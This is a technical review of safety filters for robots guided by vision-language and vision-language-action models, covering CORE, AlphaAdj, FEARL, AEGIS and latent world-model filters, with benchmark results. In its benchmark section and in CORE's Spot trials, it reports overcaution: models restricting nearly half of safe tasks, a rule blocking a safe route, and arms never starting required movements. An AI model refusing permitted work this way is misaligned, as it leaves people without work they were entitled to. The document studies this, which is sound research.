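Half the tasks are harmless, so a filter that ignores context scores 50%. Rules written beforehand scored 55%, which is hardly better than having no rules. That method used the same explanation of hazards as CORE, but its language model wrote the rules without seeing the surroundings and produced general ones, such as avoiding hazard indicators. These worked only where the danger was obvious, such as at a prominent warning sign.

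CORE failed to prevent two of the 30 violations. The team says this confirms the 90% certificate, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence.

On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials, with the same rate for harmless and unsafe tasks. Obstacle avoidance alone again completed every harmless task but prevented no violations. One trial failed because the VLM wrote an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other failures were grounding errors, in which CORE put a region in the wrong place or misidentified an object. Spot's depth readings were noisy and sparse, so the team used another neural network to fill them in.

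None of CORE's failures, in simulation or on Spot, occurred in the enforcement step. The quadratic program, which enforces the control barrier functions, always kept the robot out of the regions on its map. This was an easy test, because the motion model assumes that the robot can change its velocity immediately, which is nearly true at walking pace or below.

The theorem covers the other parts only through the detection function, which the team calibrated on the VLM's written rules. A correct rule therefore counts as a detection even if it ends up half a metre from the sign, where the robot can still drive onto the wet floor. Most failures on the real robot were of this kind. For the theorem to cover them, the team would have to measure how often the whole chain, from image to map, marks the right piece of floor.

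### Four seconds per look

The VLM takes about 4 s to produce an answer, during which a robot moving at 0.35 m/s travels 1.4 m. Placing the regions on the map takes another 0.75 s on average. In the two simulated failures caused by wrong rules, the VLM identified the hazard in a later image, too late to prevent the failure.

Ravichandran and colleagues compared five open models on 100 images from their experimental environments:

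| Model | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s |

Llava 13B scored zero because it never produced rules in the required format. Qwen3-VL reasons at length before answering, and the robot would travel more than 9 m in that time.

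Whether the smaller Gemma model would be safer than the larger one again depends on how correlated each model's errors are from one look to the next. In 11.4 s, the smaller model completes five looks and the larger one completes two. If the errors are independent, the smaller model misses 0.4% of hazards and the larger one 2.3%. If the errors are fully correlated, they miss 33% and 15% respectively. The team chose the larger model for its balance of speed and accuracy, but did not measure the correlation.

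Omitting the written justification reduced the larger Gemma model's response time to 2.8 s, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on safe regions and from 85% to 77% on unsafe ones. Removing the explanation of hazard types from the prompt saved no time and lowered accuracy on unsafe regions to 80%.

### Letting the model adjust only the caution

A faster and more modest approach is to use the VLM to adjust how cautiously the robot approaches an obstacle, without changing the failure set. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) does this with a system called AlphaAdj. Geometric sensors find the obstacles, and an ordinary barrier function keeps the robot away from them. A small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes the camera image and outputs one score between 0 and 1 for how much the robot should yield to whatever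 is in view.

The score sets α, the factor that limits how quickly the barrier function may fall. A separate cap on α depends only on the distance to the obstacle and the robot's speed:

α = α_f + (α_cap − α_f)(1 − s̃)

Here s̃ is the caution score after applying a curve that exaggerates differences in the middle of the range, and α_f is 0.05. The controller keeps α at 0.10 or above. At the top speed of 0.5 m/s, with an obstacle at least 1.5 m away, the cap is 0.30. The VLM gave a person a score of 0.513 and a cardboard box 0.357, so α is 0.14 for the person and 0.22 for the box. At the same distance, the robot may therefore approach the person only about two thirds as fast as it may approach the box.

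In AlphaAdj, α can never exceed the cap, so a wrong score can at worst make the robot behave as if it had no VLM. In CORE, a wrong answer can remove a hazard from the failure set. But AlphaAdj cannot keep a robot off a wet floor or out of a gap between cones, because the geometric sensors detect no obstacle in either place.

The system reads the score directly from the probabilities that the VLM assigns to possible answers, without having it write any text, so a query takes only 0.158 s on average. The controller runs 60 times per second and uses the latest score until the next one arrives. If the latest score is more than 1.8 s old, the controller uses the cap alone.

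In simulation, Chen and Chandra replaced a harmless object with a person without changing the geometry. AlphaAdj left 1.55 m of clearance for the person and 1.14 m for the object, while three controllers without a VLM left the same clearance for both. AlphaAdj's path around the harmless object was 1.4% longer than that of the controller with only the cap. Equal caution around everything would have made the path 5% longer.

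The extra clearance helped when the person moved. With only the cap, the robot collided with people who crossed its path at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while AlphaAdj avoided collisions up to 0.85 m/s. In a cluttered warehouse where a person standing still suddenly started to walk, all three controllers without a VLM collided in every trial, and AlphaAdj collided in none. AlphaAdj still does not guarantee safety, because it neither predicts nor bounds human motion, and a person who moves fast enough can use up the extra clearance.

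The scores also don't separate people from objects very clearly. A hospital bed received 0.553, more than a single person, which Chen and Chandra consider reasonable because beds can move. On five matched pairs of images, the average gap between person and object scores was 0.14 with the small VLM and 0.80 with GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 was too slow to use on the robot.

### How well current models judge physical hazards

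CORE's detection rate comes from 100 images of the team's own test environments. Several benchmarks measure more broadly how well VLMs judge hazards, the best-known being ASIMOV from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, built from real-world scenes and hospital injury reports. The highest agreement with the desired answers, 84.3%, came from giving the model written rules that another model had generated.

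*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which tests text, images and video separately. When a scenario was described in words, the leading models of September 2025 chose the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They did worse at judging whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk, and the best model was right 74% of the time.

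The models recognised risks less accurately on video than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped less, and its estimate of the last moment at which a robot could still prevent the injury was off by 0.75 s on average. In another test, models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle given stated limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg. In 38.6% to 75% of cases, they pointed to at least one object the robot could not safely handle. Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which is a problem for CORE because it needs both speed and accuracy.

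Newer models miss fewer hazards, but they often report danger where there is none. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. A model had to choose the right type of response (such as proceeding, refusing, asking or adding safety constraints), name the risk, and propose a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences.

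Most of Claude Opus 5.5's errors were on the cautious side. In single-image tasks that called for a safety response, it told the robot to simply proceed only 4.6% of the time, but it restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe as they stood. GPT-6 Astra had similar rates, at 6.5% and 41.7%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rarely restricted safe tasks but told the robot to proceed in 64.7% of those that needed a safety response. A robot with a small model on board may therefore drive into hazards that a large model would catch, but relying on a large model may cause it to refuse nearly half of its harmless work.

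Writing constraints, which is CORE's task, was one of the weak points. On sequences where the robot should continue under constraints, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong type of response in 30.9% of cases. When it chose correctly, it misidentified the risk in 7.1%, and when it also got the risk right, its proposed action or constraints were inadequate in 20.2%. Multiplying the success rates gives about 51% fully correct answers, even though naming half of the expected constraints was enough to pass the constraint check. The benchmark's images came from a video generator, so performance with a real camera may differ. Part of the models' success came from the written instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks right with image and text, 32.3% with the text alone and 13.2% with the image alone. A low score without the instruction is unsurprising because the correct response often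 depends on the task, but CORE's VLM has to infer its rules without knowing the robot's task.

Perception does not explain all the errors. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave language models an exact written description of a household scene, so the models had no image to misread. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions but only 77.3% of safe ones. When it had to plan a whole task in a scene with about twelve hazards, it produced a safe and successful plan in 78% of cases, while the other eight models stayed below 65%. CORE's task is closer to judging a single action than to planning a whole task, which probably makes it easier, but CORE has to repeat that judgement throughout a run.

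Google DeepMind has since extended ASIMOV to models that direct a robot over many steps. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's newest reasoning model for robots beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear.

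Robots can stop for people more easily than they can work with them. *LEASH* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on a physical robot arm, which had to move a cleaver around a person's hand and pass someone a small knife. None of the four models completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot never began the required movement. In simulation, the two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks.

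## General-purpose robot policies guarded by a small checkable part

Many robots that handle a wide range of tasks run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are too large for anyone to prove how they will behave. One strategy is to have a much smaller component choose or correct the final action, so that the guarantee only has to cover that component.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) guard the policy with a small neural network that they check before the robot runs. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead put a control barrier function after the vision-language-action model.

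### What a network verifier can prove

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a property for every input in a given range. One such property is that the network never chooses "forward" when the distance readings ahead are below 0.2 m. The verifier searches for a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds even for untested inputs in that range.

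Most verifiers compute bounds on the numbers in each layer, and these bounds get looser from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer adds them, which gives 2x₁, again between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each number gets −4 to 4, so it cannot confirm that the output stays below 3.

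More careful methods track how the numbers depend on each other, or split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the most common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so every unit can double the number of cases. A network with 64 units has up to 2⁶⁴ cases, about 18 billion billion. Good verifiers rule out most of these cases early, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete, and complete verifiers still take exponential time in the worst case.

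An annual competition shows what verification is feasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with two vision transformers, the kind of network that many VLAs use to process images. The benchmark's designers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make them verifiable. The language and vision part of SmolVLA, a small VLA, has about 256 million parameters.

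Besides the size of the network, a second obstacle is specifying which images a safety property must cover. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but verifiers check only whether small changes to one particular image alter its answer. A robot would need a property that holds for every image with, say, a child's hand near the gripper, and nobody can write down that set of images as limits on pixel values. A faster verifier would not solve this problem. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists certified robustness for a robot's trajectories among the field's most urgent open problems.

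### Splitting the policy in two

Corsi and colleagues' FEARL system divides the policy into two networks. A large controller takes the image and the instruction and outputs a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, takes the context vector and the readings of a few safety sensors and chooses the robot's action.

In the indoor domain, a wheeled robot drives to a goal named in the instruction. Its safety sensor is a laser scanner that measures 11 distances of up to 3 m, spread over the 180° in front. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward by about 6 cm. The team wrote five rules for it, such as this one:

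if rays 5, 6 and 7 all read 0.2 m or less, the action is not "forward", for any context vector

The other rules forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle on one side. The verifier checks each rule for every possible value of the context vector, so any rule it confirms will hold even if the controller has misread the image or the instruction.

The version with SmolVLA trains both parts together by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and gets +1 for reaching the goal, −0.2 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Training adjusts the safety module, the small network that produces the context vector, and some added weights in SmolVLA's language layers. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the context vector mean. In another indoor version, the team first trained the controller to output the positions of the robot and the goals, and then trained only the safety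 module.

The rewards discourage collisions but do not enforce the rules, so the trained module may still break the rules for some inputs. A verifier called ε-ProVe looks for the inputs where the module obeys them. It divides the range of inputs into boxes, tests each with 3,500 random points, and splits the boxes it cannot certify. When the robot's current input lies in a certified box, the module's action goes straight to the motors. Otherwise, a safety filter checks the action against the rules and replaces it if necessary.

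### Three simulated domains and a real robot

The other two domains have simpler rules. In the "playground", a disc must not move outwards when it is near the edge of a square. Outdoors, a four-legged robot must stay inside a 16 m by 16 m area.

| Domain | Certified share of inputs | Success without / with filter | Violations without / with filter | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
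| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

The filter prevented every violation in 100 test episodes, though the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The SmolVLA version has a larger certified share than the custom controller, but the filter replaced nine times as many of its actions and lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points. A large certified share is therefore a poor guide to how much the filter will interfere, because that depends on the inputs the robot encounters.

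Corsi and colleagues also ran an indoor version on a real Hello Robot Stretch 2 without retraining it. Over 18 episodes, the robot reached the goal 61.1% of the time both with and without the filter. It collided in 27.8% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. In one case, the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position. The robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles, because the rules depend only on the laser scanner.

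### How much the certificate adds

ε-ProVe's certificate is statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. This limits a share of the possible inputs, which is different from a share of runs or time steps.

The five indoor rules forbid an action in only about 1% of all possible combinations of readings. If the certified share refers to all combinations, as the paper defines it, the certificate allows errors in 0.4% of them. The module could therefore break a rule in about two fifths of the combinations where a rule forbids something.

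Corsi and colleagues prove a bound for the moving robot as well:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ

Here ρ is the permitted error of 0.5% and μ is the certified share. The factor d is how much more often the robot receives its most frequent inputs than it would if all inputs were equally likely. With equally likely inputs, the bound would be 0.4%. But the safety module with the custom controller has 23 inputs. If each stays within half of its range, d is at least 2²³, or about 8 million. The bound is then far above 100%, so the theorem does not explain why the experiments had no violations.

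With only three actions and five rules, a filter could check every action while the robot drives, without a certificate. Corsi and colleagues argue that finding a safe replacement action becomes slow when actions are continuous and there are many constraints, and that a certificate shows before deployment where the policy needs a filter. This helps with planning, but the real robot collided when it ran without the filter, which suggests that the filter provided most of the protection.

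Both the certificate and the filter rely on the laser scanner. If a ray returns no reading, which can happen with reflective surfaces, the real robot treats it as 3 m of free space. The rays are 18° apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at a distance of 0.2 m, so a thin chair leg can stand between two of them. If only the middle ray hits a leg, none of the five rules applies as written.

### Why the proof covers collisions but not spills

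A FEARL rule has to hold for every context vector, so it can only refer to what the safety sensors measure. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a wall but not whether a cup is full. If the robot also had a tilt sensor, a verifier could prove that the gripper never tilts by more than 10°, but the rule would apply to full and empty cups alike, and the robot could never pour a drink. To permit tilting when the cup is empty, the rule would have to rely on the context vector, which comes from the unproved controller. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a glass that should not stand near the edge of a table.

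Even collision avoidance has this problem once a robot handles objects. An arm must touch the bowl it is supposed to pick up, so a rule can't keep it away from everything. Every filter for robot arms therefore needs a way to determine which objects the arm may touch. FEARL doesn't need one because its robots only drive.

### AEGIS lets a vision-language model pick the obstacle

AEGIS, the system from Hu's team, prompts a VLM to name the one object most likely to obstruct the arm. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras capture it as a 3D point cloud. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points and represents the gripper as another. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. The usual quadratic program lets h fall by at most 10h per second, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away and 0.1 m/s from 1 cm. This takes less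 than half a millisecond per step.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming that the VLM picks the right object and that each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. The first assumption can fail because VLMs make the errors in hazard judgement described in the previous section. The second can fail because AEGIS discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove noise. If these points belong to the handle of a pan, the handle may stick out of the ellipsoid.

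The team tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark it built from 16 simulated tasks with household objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. The VLA, π0.5, collided in 82.9% of episodes on its own and in 31.1% with AEGIS. Its success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its view of the target.

### Using the VLA's own attention

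AEGIS fits the obstacle's ellipsoid only at the start of an episode, so it cannot track a moving obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, avoid the slow VLM by using the VLA's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the image affects the output. In π0.5, they found one set of weights that reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter treats this object as the target and everything else its image model detects as an obstacle. It updates both at every step, 20 times a second.

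The filter therefore infers which object the arm may touch and treats everything else as an obstacle. This is safer than AEGIS when a scene contains several fragile objects, because AEGIS infers one object to avoid and guards only that one. If the attention is spread too evenly to identify a target, the filter treats the whole scene as an obstacle. However, the choice of which object loses protection now depends on the unproved VLA. If the VLA misinterprets the instruction and reaches for a glass instead of the bowl, its attention will probably mark the glass as the target, and the filter will let the arm hit it.

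Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Without a filter, the robot collided in 76.3% of these episodes on average. With a filter that received the obstacle's true shape and position at the start but no updates, it collided in 70.8%, and with the attention-guided filter, in 26.9%. When obstacles were stationary, the robot collided more often with the attention-guided filter (27.4% of episodes) than with the filter given the true shape and position (20.8%). The attention-guided filter uses a simplified barrier condition, which the team calls a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

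### Guarding more of the arm

All the filters described so far protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. A VLM still names the hazard at the start. The filter then tracks the hazard using points in the camera image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid with it.

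*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its barrier function covers all occupied space the sensors detect, so nobody has to name the obstacles. On the real robot, an object detector finds the things the arm may touch and removes them from the map, so the robot again relies on a learned model to identify what the arm may touch.

All these tests used versions of π0.5, but the teams count collisions differently, so only the change within each row is a fair comparison:

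| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without / with filter | Task success without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Stationary | 82.9% / 31.1% | 57.8% / 67.5% |
| Attention-guided | Stationary | 82.3% / 27.4% | 56.4% / 69.3% |
| Attention-guided | Moving | 76.3% / 26.9% | 69.4% / 69.1% |
| Multi-link | Stationary | 83.4% / 27.0% | 60.0% / 60.3% |
| Multi-link | Moving | 65.6% / 27.3% | 62.9% / 61.4% |
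| Whole arm and held object | Stationary | 76.9% / 8.8% | 49.1% / 55.5% |

When Agarwal ran AEGIS on the same episodes with moving hazards, the robot collided in 35.7% of them. Agarwal counts an episode as a collision if the hazard moves by more than 1 mm. When only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% without a filter to 13.2% with the multi-link filter. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

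Hu and colleagues attribute AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. Agarwal's tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because even when the filter had the hazard's exact shape and position, the robot still collided in 21.9% of episodes with a gripper-only filter and 14.4% with the multi-link filter. Wilkinson's results point to the held object as another major cause, since leaving it out of the filter raised the collision rate from 8.8% to 23.3%.

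When no action satisfies its constraints, the attention-guided filter stops the arm. The multi-link filter instead carries out the VLA's original command, so it gives no protection when its constraints conflict. Agarwal states that the theoretical guarantee requires a stationary hazard, exact geometry and a solvable program, and treats the measured reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

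Cases where the system chose the wrong obstacle are easy to miss in these averages. In six of 624 episodes, the VLM gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, and Agarwal's filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.4%, the same as when the detector received the correct name.

### When the filter leads the VLA into unfamiliar situations

A filter can push the arm into positions that are absent from the demonstrations the VLA learned from. Hu's team saw the arm rise higher than in the training data to avoid an obstacle. The VLA then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with the multi-link filter. With Wilkinson's filter, the success rate on one group of tasks fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the VLA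 kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching.

One remedy is to slow the arm down while keeping it on its planned path. The arm then stays in familiar positions, but it cannot get past an obstacle on that path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead describes training the VLA on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after the filter moves the arm aside.

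## A safety filter computed inside a learned world model

Nakamura and colleagues developed Latent Safety Filters for failures such as spills, which a laser scanner cannot measure. The filters take the robot's state and dynamics from a world model trained on camera images, so a failure only has to be visible in an image. In the main experiment, a robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles candies without spilling any.

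Suppose the arm grips the closed end of the bag and yanks it up. The candies will fall out even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag, but the camera still shows a clean table. This state is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set. To find it with classical reachability, an engineer would have to describe the position of every candy, how the bag folds, and what counts as a spill.

### How the world model learns

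For the arm, the encoder compresses two camera images and the arm's position into a latent z. The transition model predicts the next latent ẑ′ from z and an action a. It learns from recordings of observations and actions, which don't need labels for this purpose because the next image in a recording shows what the action did.

In its simulations, the team used a recurrent state-space model, which also keeps a memory of earlier images. Training aims to let a decoder reconstruct the image from the latent, and to make the predicted latent match the one the encoder computes from the next image. Without the reconstruction, the encoder could give every image the same latent, which would be easy to predict but useless.

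For the real arm, the team used DINO-WM. Its encoder is DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large image collection. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, which gives 98,304 numbers per image. The team left this encoder unchanged and trained only the transition model, which predicts the next latent from the last three frames and actions. During training, every prediction starts from recorded images, so the model is never trained on inputs that contain its own errors.

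The recordings contain 1,300 trajectories at 15 images per second. In 1,000 of them the arm moves randomly, in 150 it picks up the bag safely, and in the other 150 it spills candy. The spills are necessary because the filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict.

### From labelled images to a margin

The classifier that supplies the margin ℓ is a small network that takes the latent as input. Its training on images labelled safe or failed minimises this loss:

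loss = average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

With δ = 0.5, a safe image that scores 0.7 adds nothing to the loss, while one that scores 0.2 adds 0.3. An unsafe image, such as one of a spill, adds 0.7 if it scores 0.2. If δ were zero, a network could reach zero loss by giving every image a score of zero.

To label the Skittles data, the lead author marked the frame in each recording at which the failure began. This took about 2.5 hours for all 1,300 recordings, or seven seconds each. Labeling was quick because the labels do not indicate how close an image is to a failure. As a result, ℓ mostly indicates whether a failure has begun rather than how close it is.

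### The Bellman equation in latent space

With latents in place of states, the safety Bellman equation becomes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(ẑ′)] }

E is an average over the next latents that the transition model predicts, weighted by their probabilities.

This equation can have several solutions. If ℓ never falls below −1, setting V to −1 everywhere also satisfies it, and the filter would then refuse every action. The team therefore adds a discount factor γ below 1:

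V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(ẑ′)] }

This version has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it, but it gives less weight to later failures. Suppose a spill is unavoidable, and ℓ is 1 before it and −1 afterwards. Then V is 1 − 2γᵏ when the spill is k steps away. With γ = 0.9, V is still positive seven steps before the spill, which is about half a second at 15 steps per second. The team used γ = 0.9999, which makes V negative more than seven minutes before the spill.

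### Training the backup policy in imagination

The equation can't be solved on a grid when the latent has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the team uses reinforcement learning instead. For the arm, a critic network learns to estimate V, and an actor network learns to choose the action with the highest value. The actor becomes the backup policy.

Both networks train entirely inside the world model. Each imagined run starts from the latent of a randomly chosen recorded image, because an invented latent might not correspond to any real scene. The transition model then predicts the results of the chosen actions, and the critic adjusts its estimates to fit the discounted equation. In the car experiment described below, the team stopped each run after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded data. Because this training happens in imagination, the actor can learn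 to rescue the bag without a human demonstration or more spilled candy.

On the real robot, the filter predicts the latent ẑ′ that would follow the task policy's next action. If V(ẑ′) is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory ε could be zero, but the team set it to 0.3 for the arm to allow for numerical errors and delays.

### A simulated car with a known answer

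The first experiment uses a task that classical reachability can solve, so the team could compare the latent filter with the correct answer. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and must steer to avoid a circular obstacle. The latent filter receives an overhead image and the car's heading. A second filter, trained with the same reinforcement learning method, receives the true state, dynamics and margin.

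The latent filter classified states as safe or unsafe almost as well as the filter that used the true state. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.984, compared with 0.987. The latent filter mistook 1.4% of unsafe states for safe ones, compared with 5% for the other filter, but raised more false alarms. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the latent backup policy avoided it in 240 cases and the backup policy that used the true state in 246.

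The team then removed all right turns from the world model's training data. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The filter was too cautious because the data left out a way to escape. Missing data about a hazard can instead make a filter too permissive, since a world model trained without examples of spills has no basis for predicting one.

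### Toppling blocks and spilling candy

In the second simulation, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over, so a rule against contact would be too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

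The task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking over blocks, but it still knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs. The latent filter reduced this to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter, which estimates the risk of a future failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. With a permitted risk of 10%, blocks fell in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 5% reduced this to 22%, but the arm failed to finish the task in another 70% of runs.

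For the Skittles experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad task policy. People demonstrated the task with the bag's opening sealed and lifted it by the other end, so the policy learned a grasp that spills candy from an open bag. The team ran each method 15 times. Without the filter, candy fell out in 11 runs, often about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it fell out in four, a 63.6% reduction. Three of those spills involved a single Skittle, and the other about a quarter of the bag. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be as high as about 50%, at 95% confidence.

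The filter did not interfere with a good task policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, slowed sideways movements, and let the person lift the bag by its open end.

To test the filter on unfamiliar bags, the team replayed a recorded movement that spills candy. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, although it had been trained only with red bags on a wooden surface. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. The team suspects that DINOv2 represents the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model has only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

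### What is lost compared with classical reachability

Classical reachability guards against the worst disturbance within stated bounds, whereas the latent equation averages over possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a latent with value 0.5 in 90% of cases and, in the other 10%, to one with value −0.5, where a spill is unavoidable. The average is 0.4, above the arm's threshold of 0.3, so a filter using it would allow the action. A classical filter would use the worst case, −0.5, and block the action. Nakamura's team notes that the latent filter could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes. DINO-WM, which the team used on the real arm, predicts only one outcome, so the filter there does not average at all.

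The solution is also approximate. The critic may overestimate how safe a latent is, and the actor may miss an action that would have prevented the failure. In the car experiment, the backup policy collided from ten starting states where a collision was avoidable. For a real arm, nobody has an exact solution that could reveal such errors.

Even an exact solution would only assure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it. If the transition model wrongly predicts that the candies stay in the bag, V can be positive and satisfy the equation exactly even though the real bag spills. The team acknowledges that its implementation has no formal assurance, so none of the four kinds of guarantee introduced at the start applies, and the evidence for its safety is the measured failure rate.

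The observed failures are consistent with these limits. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute failures in simulation to wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal address this problem by adapting the safety analysis to prediction errors. In the hardware tests, occasional spills of one or two Skittles probably happened because the cameras could not see where the candies lay inside the bag. A more serious spill happened when the bag's open end was out of view of both cameras. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent filters generally assume the latent contains everything relevant to safety.

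### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to the backup policy may keep the candy in the bag by never lifting the bag. A control barrier function would change the action only as much as needed for safety, and in principle the safety value function can serve as one. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works poorly with the original latent filter and proposes a modified version, LatentCBF.

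One problem is that the switch-like margin has nearly the same value for all safe latents, so V barely distinguishes a gentle action from a risky one until the last moment. LatentCBF trains the margin on the same labels but adds a penalty that keeps the margin's slope near a chosen value on the straight lines between safe and failed latents. In a car simulation, this reduced the largest jump in the margin between two time steps by 86%, with no loss of accuracy.

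The team proves that V can be at most

max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}

times as steep as the margin. L limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart, and the theorem requires γL to be below 1. This means that a gradual margin leads to a gradual V, but it does not prove that a steep margin leads to a steep V. The support for that comes from the experiments. The condition is also strict. With the original filter's γ of 0.9999, the distance between two nearby states may grow by at most about 0.01% per step. A bag of candy probably violates this, since two similar pulls can end with and without a spill.

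The other problem is that the critic learns mainly from the backup policy's cautious actions, which may never include grasping the bag. A barrier function needs accurate values for actions close to those the task policy proposes, so LatentCBF takes half of its imagined runs from a task policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) extends this by running the filter during training, so that the critic learns from the same mixture of original and corrected actions that occurs when the filter is in use.

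During operation, LatentCBF looks for the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ c × (Q(z, a_backup) − ε)

Q(z, a) is the critic's value for taking action a in latent z, and c is a number below 1. With c = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, if the backup action has a value of 0.65, any other action needs a value of at least 0.56. Because Q is a neural network, choosing an action is not a quadratic program, so the filter samples up to 7,600 actions and checks them all in about 10 ms.

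The team tested LatentCBF on a Skittles task with 20 runs from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Candy spilled | No spill, bag not lifted | Bag lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |
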